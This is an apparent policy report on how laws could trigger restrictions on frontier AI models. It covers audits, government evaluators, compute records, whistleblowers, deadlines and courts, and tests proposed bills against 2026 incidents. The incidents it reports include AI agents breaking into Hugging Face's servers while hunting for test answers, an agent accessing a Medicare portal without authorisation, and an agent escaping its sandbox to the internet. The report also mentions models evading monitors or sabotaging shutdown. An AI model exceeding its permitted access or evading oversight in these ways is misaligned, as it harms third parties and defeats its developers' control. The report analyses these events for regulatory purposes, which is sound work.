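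Another reply is to let outsiders judge the evaluators. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can tell competent, tough investigators from friendly ones. Anthropic's redactions six weeks later showed that this approach is limited when evidence must stay secret, in which case someone with access has to check the auditor's work.

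*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes such a body, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A public register could also list who audited each developer, who paid, how much access the auditor had and what it concluded. But an auditor that passes every model may be lax or may have safe clients, so the overseer would have to repeat some audits. If it repeated one in ten, chosen at random, an auditor that had wrongly passed five models would have a 41% chance of having at least one of those five audits repeated. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the overseer could repeat a much larger share.

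None of this answers Gyges's last complaint. Only a law can give an evaluator access that the developer cannot revoke.

### Government evaluators on site

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access", comparing them to the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Bank supervisors, however, do not need the bank's permission. The SAFE AI Act draft would come closer to bank supervision by placing government evaluators inside AI companies.

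Continuous supervision suits an industry whose products change between inspections. Supervisors can attend meetings, ask why a team abandoned a test and follow up on a surprising result the same day. They can also see models that the company uses only internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examined the danger from AI agents inside the companies, but it covered only one month.

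Supervising the six signatories of the White House accord would take a manageable 120 people, assuming 20 per company, as at the largest banks. That is far fewer than the companies employ, but far more than the two and a half people METR had at Anthropic. Recruiting the supervisors would be harder than paying them, because the companies compete for the same experts.

Supervisors who spend years inside a company may come to share its outlook or hope to work there. Rotating them reduces this risk but loses some knowledge of the company. Even well-informed supervisors may not act. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. Permanent access helps supervisors judge whether a threshold has been crossed, but a rule is still needed to determine what happens if it has.

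Government evaluators can also cause accidents. After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring. It was able to resume most of its evaluations around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A legal trigger that depended on those tests would have had no new results for weeks. A law would need to name a second evaluator or specify how long an old result remains valid.

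### Compute records

Records of computing power are less informative than tests of a model, but easier to check against outside evidence. Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed the chips would perform 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of full speed the total is 6.9 × 10²⁵, and at 60% it is 1.04 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

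Records of chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use can confirm how many chips a developer used and for how many days. An auditor also needs the training logs to determine whether the model crossed the threshold. The purchase, billing and electricity records are most useful for showing that a developer could not have exceeded a limit, because the maximum computation depends only on the hardware. They cannot rule out training on rented chips that the auditor doesn't know about.

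### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal that a company never ran a test or left out a result, which statistical analysis, however careful, would not uncover. Insiders knew about the liver reactions in the Gelsinger trial before the FDA did, and about IndyMac's backdated capital months before the public did.

California's SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who tell the authorities about a serious danger, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But its special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team, a contractor or an outside evaluator may notice a problem first. Federal banking law protects employees of the banking agencies as well as employees of the banks, which is sensible because an agency official approved IndyMac's backdating.

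Whistleblowers can be mistaken or have a grudge, and they often see only part of the evidence. Their reports are a good reason to start an inspection, but a poor reason to stop a model before inspecting it. Employees who own shares in the company or fear for their careers may stay silent, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that no threshold has been crossed.

### What an outsider could check today

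*Frontier AI Auditing* ranks audits on four levels by how much confidence they can give. The lowest level matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more access and examines the company as a whole, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the top level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

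| Claim | Could an evaluator with full access check it now? |
|---|---|
| The developer ran the tests it promised | Yes, from its records |
| A training run stayed below a compute threshold | Usually, unless the total is close or some of the chips are hidden |
| A model can do something dangerous | Yes, if it does so under controlled conditions |
| A model cannot do something dangerous | No; a failed attempt is only weak evidence |
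| Research is going at least twice as fast as before | Only roughly, as METR's interval shows |
| A model will behave in use as it did in tests | No |
| The company has disclosed every model and incident | No, though an insider might reveal an omission |

Rules about conduct, such as a duty to run a test or keep a record, can be strictly enforced now. Limits on how dangerous a model may be need wide margins and mild initial consequences. Cotra thinks even talking about verification is premature for the risk of losing control of AI, because companies' claims about it are too imprecise to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce more evidence first. A legislature could help with both verification and evidence-gathering by requiring companies to publish claims specific enough to test.

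Some checks may also get harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Audit results can also go out of date within days or weeks as a company changes its models and the software around them. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes attaching conditions to each finding and automatically withdrawing the finding when those conditions no longer hold.

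## How could a trigger be protected from delay and from misuse?

Even if a legislature chooses a sensible indicator and a competent body to check it, the trigger can still fire late, because delays can occur at four points.

| Where delay enters | Banks and drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody measures the indicator | Gene therapy researchers promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious events | No American federal law requires tests for dangerous capabilities |
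| Nobody makes the finding | The FDIC did not substantially downgrade Signature Bank until the day before it failed | METR's review of Anthropic's position on 15 July came out in November |
| Nobody acts on the finding | The GAO judged that regulators should have been tougher with 37 of 72 troubled banks | The FRONTIER Act (July text) would let the Secretary ignore a verifier's referral |
| Somebody moves the threshold | The Bank Board cut thrifts' minimum capital from 5% to 3% | Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause |

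Vague thresholds make the second kind of delay more likely. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, observed that Anthropic expected to reach its next safety level within two years but had not specified which capabilities would put a model at that level. xAI had named its tests, but not the scores that would lead to a response.

### When companies move their own thresholds

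In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if a model's abilities outgrew the safeguards its policy required. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The new policy still allowed for a delay, but only if Anthropic judged that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

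Some policies have included an advance exception for competition. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework said the company might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause. The reasoning is that a second dangerous model adds less harm than the first.

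Letting a developer relax its safeguards when a competitor does may make sense for one company, but it works badly for a group. If five developers all have this option, the least cautious can lower the standard for all five. A law that binds every developer removes this reason to relax safeguards, at least within one country.

A company may act carefully even without a binding commitment. Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next model from November to January at the earliest, and says it used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls such steps experiments rather than permanent commitments (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders in a letter to have the government, "not AI companies",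 set binding standards (ARI, 2026).

### A duty to act

Prompt corrective action (PCA) shows that a duty to act can work. Regulators nearly always closed critically undercapitalised banks on time, because a bank's capital ratio triggered the duty whether or not they wanted to act. Under section 39, the duty began only after regulators asked a bank for a plan, so most of them rarely asked. In an AI law, the duty should therefore begin with an event that the regulator does not control, such as an auditor's referral or a developer's failure to submit a test result.

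A trigger could require an official to decide whether to impose a restriction, rather than require the restriction itself. The official would have, say, 14 days after a referral to order a restriction or explain in writing why none was necessary. The official could then reject a false alarm, which a duty to restrict would not allow. The official could also decide badly, but the record would show who made the decision and when.

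In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, unless the statute limits that discretion. Prisoners on death row had asked the FDA to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, and the agency had refused. But courts can order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires, so they could enforce a statutory duty to answer each referral within 14 days. Somebody would still need standing to sue, which requires a concrete injury, and a person who merely fears a catastrophe would probably not qualify.

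### Deadlines and defaults

A default outcome can take effect without anyone going to court. In 1984 Congress, responding to the Environmental Protection Agency's slowness, provided that if the agency failed to set treatment standards for certain hazardous wastes by fixed dates, a ban on disposing of them on land would take effect. This gave companies that needed to dispose of the waste a reason to want the standards on time, and the agency issued the last main set in May 1990, the month of the final deadline. The Federal Reserve's overdue early-remediation rule had a deadline but no such default.

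The best default depends on how many people already rely on the model. Before release, blocking the model until officials decide mainly hurts the developer and its potential customers. Once hospitals or power companies use a model, an automatic shutdown could be dangerous, so a milder default, such as a ban on adding users or tools, makes more sense. The FDA had far more trouble pausing Elevidys, which was already on sale, than it usually has pausing an experimental drug.

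Short deadlines may also produce false alarms, as critics say the FDA's 30-day limit does. A law could allow one short extension with published reasons, so that an official who needs another week does not have to choose between approval and a ban.

### A second agency

Under American banking law, the FDIC can act against a bank itself if the bank's main regulator does not respond adequately to the FDIC's recommendation for enforcement within 60 days. This backup worked poorly at Washington Mutual before the bank failed in 2008. An agreement between the agencies required the FDIC to show that the bank posed a heightened risk before sending in more examiners, but the FDIC needed those examiners to assess the risk. A backup agency for AI would need its own access to models and test results. IndyMac's backdated capital helped keep the FDIC out of that case, which is another reason not to let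 the main regulator control the backup agency's access.

Adding an agency also adds errors. Suppose each of two agencies independently misses 40% of dangerous models and wrongly restricts 5% of harmless ones.

| Who can restrict a model | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models restricted |
|---|---|---|
| One agency | 40% | 5% |
| Either of two | 16% | 9.75% |
| Only both together | 64% | 0.25% |

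Letting either agency act alone suits mild measures, for which false alarms do little harm. Requiring both to agree would protect companies well, but would miss most of the dangerous models.

Two federal agencies may also give in to the same pressure. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended legal protections that had made it hard for presidents to dismiss agency officials. State regulators are harder for a president to influence. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Having many state regulators would increase the trade-off that comes with having two agencies, with more chances to catch a danger but also more false alarms.

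### Waivers and reviews

PCA lets a regulator delay closing a bank past the 90-day deadline only if it gives written reasons and the FDIC consents. This waiver did not become a loophole, since even the banks that missed the deadline closed within six weeks of it. It is harder to know how the waiver would have worked without the requirement for FDIC consent.

Immediately publishing the reasons for a waiver could start a run on a bank. With AI, publishing the details of a danger could help an attacker. A regulator could announce the waiver and its general grounds at once, then publish the technical evidence after the developer has fixed the problem. Mehta would borrow "guided discretion" from the Basel rules, under which officials must respond publicly to a standard indicator but keep the final decision, so the public would see any delay but officials could still delay.

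A mandatory review after a failure gives officials another reason to act, provided that the reviewers can withstand political pressure. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government created in 2022 to investigate major hacks, was not established by statute and had no power to demand evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025, during its inquiry into a breach of American telecoms companies. The inspectors general who review bank failures, by contrast, are required to do so by statute.

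Bank reviews start only after the insurance fund has lost money, which would be too late for a catastrophic AI incident. A better design would also review near misses, restrictions that a court overturned, and a random sample of referrals that officials rejected. Officials would then have to answer for false alarms as well as delays.

### Small steps first

Officials will usually leave a model alone if their only other option is to shut it down. An AI law could give them intermediate options, much as the FDA can impose a partial clinical hold.

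| Step | What sets it off | What the regulator must do | If the regulator misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | One indicator crosses its threshold, or a required result is missing | Order independent tests within 7 days | The developer may not add users or tools |
| Contain | A test confirms the danger | Confine the model to a secure setting within 14 days | The confinement takes effect anyway |
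| Suspend | Containment fails, or several independent tests agree | Suspend the model within 72 hours | A 14-day suspension begins, and a court reviews it |

Regulators can also use mild steps to postpone severe ones. The Federal Reserve was still preparing an informal agreement with Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed. The law should therefore limit how long a case can stay at each step and let officials skip steps in an emergency.

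Companies might try to stay just below each threshold. Mehta proposes basing the ordinary restrictions on measurements averaged over weeks to a few quarters, so that one flattering result changes little. A failed test for a dangerous capability can still tighten them at once. The drawback of averaging is that a company whose model has really become safer must wait for the old results to drop out.

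### A fixed wait

A legislature could also slow AI development without requiring anyone to find a danger. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. Amodei's November essay proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research into making future models more capable, but it can still use it for safety and security work.

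Researchers can keep using the old model during the wait. Suppose the next generation would take 180 days of research with the old model, and the new model speeds up research either twofold or tenfold.

| Waiting period | Time to the next generation if research is 2 times as fast | If research is 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
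| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

With a twofold speed-up, the 14-day wait adds only 8% to the time. The wait matters more when AI speeds up research more. A 90-day wait would keep generations at least 90 days apart in most cases, however fast research became. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If six generations separated today's models from dangerously powerful ones, Anthropic's rule would add at most 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed law.

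A fixed wait gives officials little opportunity for delay or favouritism, but someone has to decide what counts as a new frontier model. A developer could present one large advance as ten small ones, or keep extending a model's training so that it never officially ends. The exemption for safety work is also hard to police, because better ways of controlling a model can make it more useful for other research. The FDA's 30-day wait before a trial includes a review, and the wait for AI models should too. Without a review, the only certain effect is to delay all development, including that of harmless and beneficial models.

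### How much proof?

A trigger that stops the wrong model can destroy a small company or deprive patients of a useful tool. How much evidence to require depends on the cost of each error. If a missed alarm costs M, a false alarm costs F, and p is the probability that a model is dangerous, intervening is better on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M).

If a false alarm and a missed danger would do equal harm, the government should intervene only when danger is more likely than not. If missing the danger would do 19 times as much harm, a 5% probability is enough. But a restriction does more harm the longer it lasts. If the harm from a false alarm grows twelvefold over several months, the required probability rises from 5% to 39%. This supports a low standard of proof for a short first order and a higher one for each renewal. The calculation assumes that the restriction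 would avert the danger, which officials should also have to show.

The government should carry the burden of proof for a long suspension, but it cannot meet that burden if the developer holds all the evidence. A developer that withholds required test results should therefore face mild restrictions until it supplies them. The law should list in advance what developers must supply, to prevent open-ended searches for wrongdoing.

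### Ending a restriction

Expiry dates like those in the FRONTIER Act protect companies, but a dangerous model could return to use if the government fails to renew a suspension in time. Under a partial expiry, the model could then return to supervised use inside the company, but not to the public until an official or judge has decided whether to allow it. To keep the remaining limits from becoming permanent, they should also lapse after a further fixed period unless a judge approves them.

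Exit conditions can be too lax, as they were for Juno's cancer therapy, or too strict, as they may have been for the spinal injection that the FDA held for 21 months. An AI regulator should state what the developer must fix, have an independent evaluator test the fix, and answer within a set time. The evaluator should use new tests, since a developer can train a model to pass the old ones without removing the danger.

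Parekh reports that Amodei's preferred long-term rule would block models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security, rather than cap the computing power spent on capabilities research. A developer could then resume by improving its safeguards, whereas a cap on computing power would apply regardless of them. The difficulty is measuring whether the safeguards match the model's capabilities.

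### Replacing a bad measure

Today's compute thresholds are already a poor proxy, and a law that fixed them permanently would prevent anyone from correcting them. But a regulator with the power to correct a bad threshold can also loosen a good one, as the Bank Board did when it could not afford to close thrifts.

Mehta suggests reviewing the reporting rules at least once a year, with a faster procedure when a new kind of risk appears. A legislature could review thresholds the same way, with two added protections. Any change would need published evidence that the new measure predicts danger better, and a looser threshold would not apply to companies already under restriction. The second protection would have stopped the Bank Board from declaring failing thrifts healthy by changing the test. It would need an exception for a company that can show the old measure was wrong in its case.

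The law could also require the regulator to retire a measure that has stopped working. The FRONTIER Act's July text would let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, which protects small developers from expanding regulation but would keep officials from correcting a threshold that is too high.

### Political targeting

Officials may use safety powers to punish a company they dislike or to help its competitor. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association claimed that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers and banks to cut ties with the group because of its politics. The Supreme Court held unanimously that such coercion, if it happened, violated the First Amendment. Regulators with broad discretion can apply such pressure without issuing an order.

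Governments can intervene arbitrarily even without a predefined trigger, as the June 2026 directive against Anthropic showed. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, reports that AI executives who had supported President Trump's deregulation came to see his improvised restrictions as worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects that policymakers who lack a better mechanism will respond to frightening progress by shutting down "a lab or two" or banning new models. Amodei would let the government block training as well as releases, but wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions.

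Publishing the same thresholds for every developer makes favouritism easier to spot. Publication helps less if officials choose which developers to test, so every frontier model should face the same tests on the same schedule. The law could also require a log of contacts between political appointees and the officials handling a case. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, however, gives much of the work to an under secretary who is appointed by the Commerce Secretary without Senate confirmation and has no fixed term.

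### Courts and the Constitution

The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the federal government deprives a company of its property, but in an emergency the hearing can come afterwards. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the FDIC suspend a bank official charged with a felony without a prior hearing, even though the official might wait up to 90 days for a decision. The Court relied partly on a grand jury's independent finding that there were grounds for the charge. An AI regulator that acts on an independent evaluator's finding should therefore be in a stronger position than one that relies only on its own suspicion.

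Review could be much faster than the Constitution requires. When a federal judge issues a restraining order without hearing the other side, the order normally lasts no more than 14 days and can be extended once. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer subject to a provisional order could wait 44 days to reach a court. Congress could let a judge review the order within a week, in a closed session if the evidence is secret, and keep the restriction in place until then.

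A law that automatically suspended a model when a private auditor reported a danger might be challenged in court, because the auditor would in effect exercise government power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a similar delegation, a law that let some coal producers set binding wages and hours for their competitors. Requiring an official to confirm the auditor's finding would reduce this legal risk, but it would again allow delay, so the official would need a deadline of perhaps two or three days.

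Developers could also invoke freedom of speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts have not settled how far this reasoning extends to a model's weights or answers. A restriction based on what a model can do, such as carry out a cyberattack, should be easier to defend than one based on the opinions it expresses.

### Would rivals abroad gain?

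Foreign developers could catch up if only American ones had to wait. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. In the example above, a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would set American developers back 30 to 45 days per generation if AI doubled the speed of research, and 54 to 81 days if it made research ten times as fast. A six-month lead would last four to six generations in the first case and two to three in the second, assuming the rival's pace did not change.

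This is a real drawback, and it is why Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable but supports a slower pace. He argues that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that export controls on chips can help preserve it. A delay can also protect a lead if the developer uses the time to improve security, because a foreign government gains more from stealing a finished model than from a few extra weeks of research. None of these arguments justifies an unlimited series of delays. A law could let the government shorten the wait if a foreign rival came close, but that exception would need a published finding and a second agency's agreement. Without them, it would work like the companies' own clauses.

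### Would incumbents gain?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Sacks says large companies can absorb the rules' fixed costs, but those costs do not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. Fixed costs do weigh more on small companies. A $20 million compliance bill is 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion, and 40% for one that earns $50 million. Clinical holds likewise hurt small drug companies more than large ones.

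The usual remedy is to cover only developers at or near the frontier, as Amodei proposes, which would spare most of the companies Sacks has in mind. This would still burden a start-up trying to reach the frontier, and it could miss smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Publicly funding the required tests and setting firm deadlines for the regulator to respond would reduce the burden on newcomers. Anthropic might profit from its own proposal, which is a good reason to examine the details, but that doesn't settle whether the rule would prevent harm.

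### Is resilience a better investment?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on model capabilities. They want reformed institutions, a broad set of defences, and much more attention to resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from harm). They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, a trigger that stops one company's model would protect people only until another developer offered a similar one.

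Kapoor and colleagues' own tests give a reason to be careful about triggers based on AI-driven research. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that frontier AI agents had produced, which suggests that strong results on easily checked tasks can lead people to overestimate how much research AI can do alone. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

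Neither of the two approaches can easily replace the other. In November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, though the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. Keeping such a model off the market could give cryptographers time, but only better standards would remove the weakness. Better encryption, however, would do little to stop a model that was sabotaging its developer's safety systems. Bank regulation combines the two approaches, with deposit insurance to limit the damage from failures and capital rules to make them less likely. There is no evidence yet on how a government should divide its money and attention between them for AI.

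## Would the proposed triggers have fired on the events of 2026?

Three well-documented AI incidents in 2026 involved OpenAI's models, and in November Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. None of the bills before Congress was law at the time, but these events can be used to test their triggers. Whether a trigger would have fired depends largely on who knew what, and when.

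| Event | When it happened | When the company knew | When a government knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 20 July, with warning signs from late May | 21 July at the latest |
| Medicare portal breach | 19 June | 12 August at the latest | 11 September |
| Escape that led to OpenAI's September pause | 20 September | Within 18 minutes | 25 September at the latest |
| AI-accelerated progress at Anthropic | Disputed | August, as a near miss | 10 November at the latest |

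The FRONTIER Act (July text) would allow an emergency order if a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The rival *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order only after determining that a listed incident has occurred. This is narrower than the test Law360 described, a capability for "catastrophic harm". The list covers sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count.

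The third test is hypothetical, since no bill contains it in this form. It would require officials to restrict a model once it could break into protected systems without human direction, or once AI had doubled the pace of a developer's research.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI models broke into its servers while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. The models were looking for answers to the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal research model, never meant for release, did most of the damage.

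In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission and saw activity on a message board that agents had improvised. The managers who handled a related outage on 5 July did not grasp what this meant, and testing resumed within days. Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July and told the public the next day.

The models' conduct fits the FRONTIER Act's definition, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. It is less clear whether the incident was severe enough, because the agents took limited private data. The Commerce Secretary would have had to argue that the model could plausibly do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident, which was conceivable, since the agents had gained control of several groups of servers. The risk would have been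 harder to call "present or impending", because OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and said in an update on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model (OpenAI, 2026).

An order could still have set conditions for restarting. The House bill would let the Secretary restrict internal use that lacks specified safeguards. OpenAI had left its usual monitors off during these tests, and it estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

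The AI Kill Switch Act may not cover the incident that its sponsors use to argue for it. The break-in happened during structured testing, which the bill excludes. The bill is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so its drafters may not have considered such a case. They could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment. It is fairly clear that the sponsors want the bill to cover such incidents. In August the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) quoted him as saying that Congress should pass it this year because advanced models were already hacking other companies.

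Two other phrases in the bill are open to dispute. The agents mostly pursued the goal OpenAI had given them, solving the test, but used means it had not allowed. The bill also covers companies that offer their technology to others, but it doesn't make clear whether an order could apply to a model that such a company keeps to itself.

The models would clearly have met the capability threshold, because they had just broken into a protected system. Officials could have acted on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began.

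### The Medicare portal

In June an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It retrieved public and non-public files, but the AI Incident Database records no known access to personal Medicare information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct the delays in reporting the breach. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of old training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI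 hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive he was disappointed by the late disclosure.

Taking files from a statistics portal falls far short of a catastrophic risk, so the FRONTIER Act would not have supported an emergency order. The AI Kill Switch Act might have supported one if "goal" includes the means a model uses and if this run was not structured testing.

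The bills' reporting rules would have mattered more. The FRONTIER Act would have given OpenAI 72 hours, until 15 August, to report a "loss of control", a term the bill does not define. The AI Kill Switch Act would have given it 15 days, until 27 August. Both dates are earlier than 10 September, but the reports would have gone to American officials, and neither bill requires anyone to tell Australia. Both periods also start only when the developer learns of the incident, so neither would have shortened the 54 days between the breach and OpenAI's record of it.

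### The September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web during a training run got onto the internet and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and staff received it three minutes later, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). OpenAI stopped that run, and on 25 September it announced a pause in all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October.

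OpenAI considered the escape less severe than its earlier incidents. It imposed the wider pause because its safety case, the argument that the training was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying the incident had exposed a gap in its controls.

An agent that visits a chatbot does not obviously threaten 50 lives, so an order under the FRONTIER Act would have been hard to justify. The case under the AI Kill Switch Act is stronger but still uncertain. Training is arguably not "structured testing", and the model got around a restriction without permission, but it did so while working on its assigned task. The developer's report would have been due on 5 October, four days after the pause ended.

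Both bills would also have left the decision to officials serving a president who opposed intervention. President Trump said that week the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

The capability threshold might have been met earlier. On 26 August OpenAI wrote that its Astra-class models "may have cyber-critical capabilities". If "may" is enough to meet the threshold, officials would have had to restrict those models 25 days before the escape. It is unclear whether the escaped model was one of them.

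### Anthropic's expected acceleration

Anthropic's statement of 10 November involved no incident, so the AI Kill Switch Act would not have applied. The FRONTIER Act probably would not have either, since faster research does not by itself pose a "present or impending" catastrophic risk.

Whether a capability threshold would have fired depends on whether forecasts count. Anthropic said it had met its threshold because of what it expected from future models, while METR's measurements put the acceleration of research just below a factor of two. Counting forecasts could allow the state to intervene before faster research had produced a dangerous model, but it would also give companies a reason to make low forecasts or none at all. Counting only measurements would avoid this problem but delay intervention.

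*The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account of a future AI law by Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses a measure that doesn't require a forecast. The company in the story must tell the government within four business days after the share of work done by AI rises sharply.

### The answers compared

The table gives the earliest date officials could have acted. It assumes that the bills cover all the models involved and that the capability rule has the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting deadline. An asterisk marks an answer that depends on interpretation.

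| Event | FRONTIER Act: officials may suspend or restrict the model | AI Kill Switch Act: officials may order a proportionate response | Capability threshold: officials must restrict the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Possibly,* 21 July | Possibly,* 21 July | Yes, 21 July |
| Medicare | No | Possibly,* 27 August | Probably,* 15 August |
| September escape | Probably not* | Possibly,* 25 September | Possibly,* 26 August |
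| Anthropic | Probably not* | No | Possibly,* 10 November |

Nine of the twelve answers would be disputed, including all but one of those that could have led to intervention. The state could not have issued an order before either break-in.

### An illustrative schedule

The following schedule is the author's own, and no legislature has proposed it. It uses mild steps before severe ones, and each deadline runs from an event the regulator does not control.

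| Step | Indicator | Verifier | Duty | Deadline | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | A model gains access its developer did not authorise | A government examiner, from the company's logs | The developer reports; the regulator warns anyone affected | 72 hours after any employee notices; 48 more for the warning | The examiner confirms that the developer has fixed the cause |
| Test | A model breaks into another organisation's system, a developer files two reports in 90 days, or its upper estimate of the research speed-up reaches 2 | An evaluator whom the regulator chooses | The regulator stops any run involved and orders independent tests | Order within 7 days of the report; results 30 days later | The results are below the "contain" thresholds |
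| Contain | Tests show that a model can break into protected systems undirected, or that research is going twice as fast | The same evaluator, or another if the developer objects | The regulator confines the model and any stronger one to a secure setting, and bars them from building successors | 72 hours after the results, then automatic | New tests show that the safeguards hold, or that the indicator is back below its threshold |
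| Suspend | A model gets out of its secure setting | The examiner, from the logs | The regulator suspends the model's training and use | 24 hours after the report; a judge reviews within 7 days | The developer fixes the cause, or 14 days pass without a judge's extension |

The schedule would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Even if OpenAI had reported both the late-May sighting and the 5 July outage, the second report would have been due by 8 July and the order for tests by 15 July, four days after the break-in began. If the May team had not reported what it saw, no tests would have been ordered before the break-in. Once OpenAI had traced the attack on 20 July, the order would have followed by 30 July, the results by 29 August and containment by 1 September. By then OpenAI had already slowed its own frontier training, as *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its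 AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August.

The schedule would also have missed the Medicare breach in June, because nobody at OpenAI noticed it. But the regulator would have had to warn Australia by 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI's email.

The September escape would have triggered a suspension by 24 September if the August tests had led to containment and the escaped model was at least as capable as the one tested. That suspension looks like a false alarm judged by damage, but justified judged by whether the developer's safety case still held. OpenAI itself chose a wider pause than the trigger would have required.

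At Anthropic, the private August estimate would have triggered independent tests, with results due by 10 October. METR spent about ten weeks on its assessment, so a 30-day assessment might have been less precise. A central estimate of 1.9 would not have led to containment.

| Event | What the schedule would have done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Ordered tests four days after the break-in began, at best | Missed alarm |
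| Medicare | Nothing in June, then a faster warning to Australia | Missed alarm |
| September escape | Suspended the model by 24 September | False alarm, judged by damage alone |
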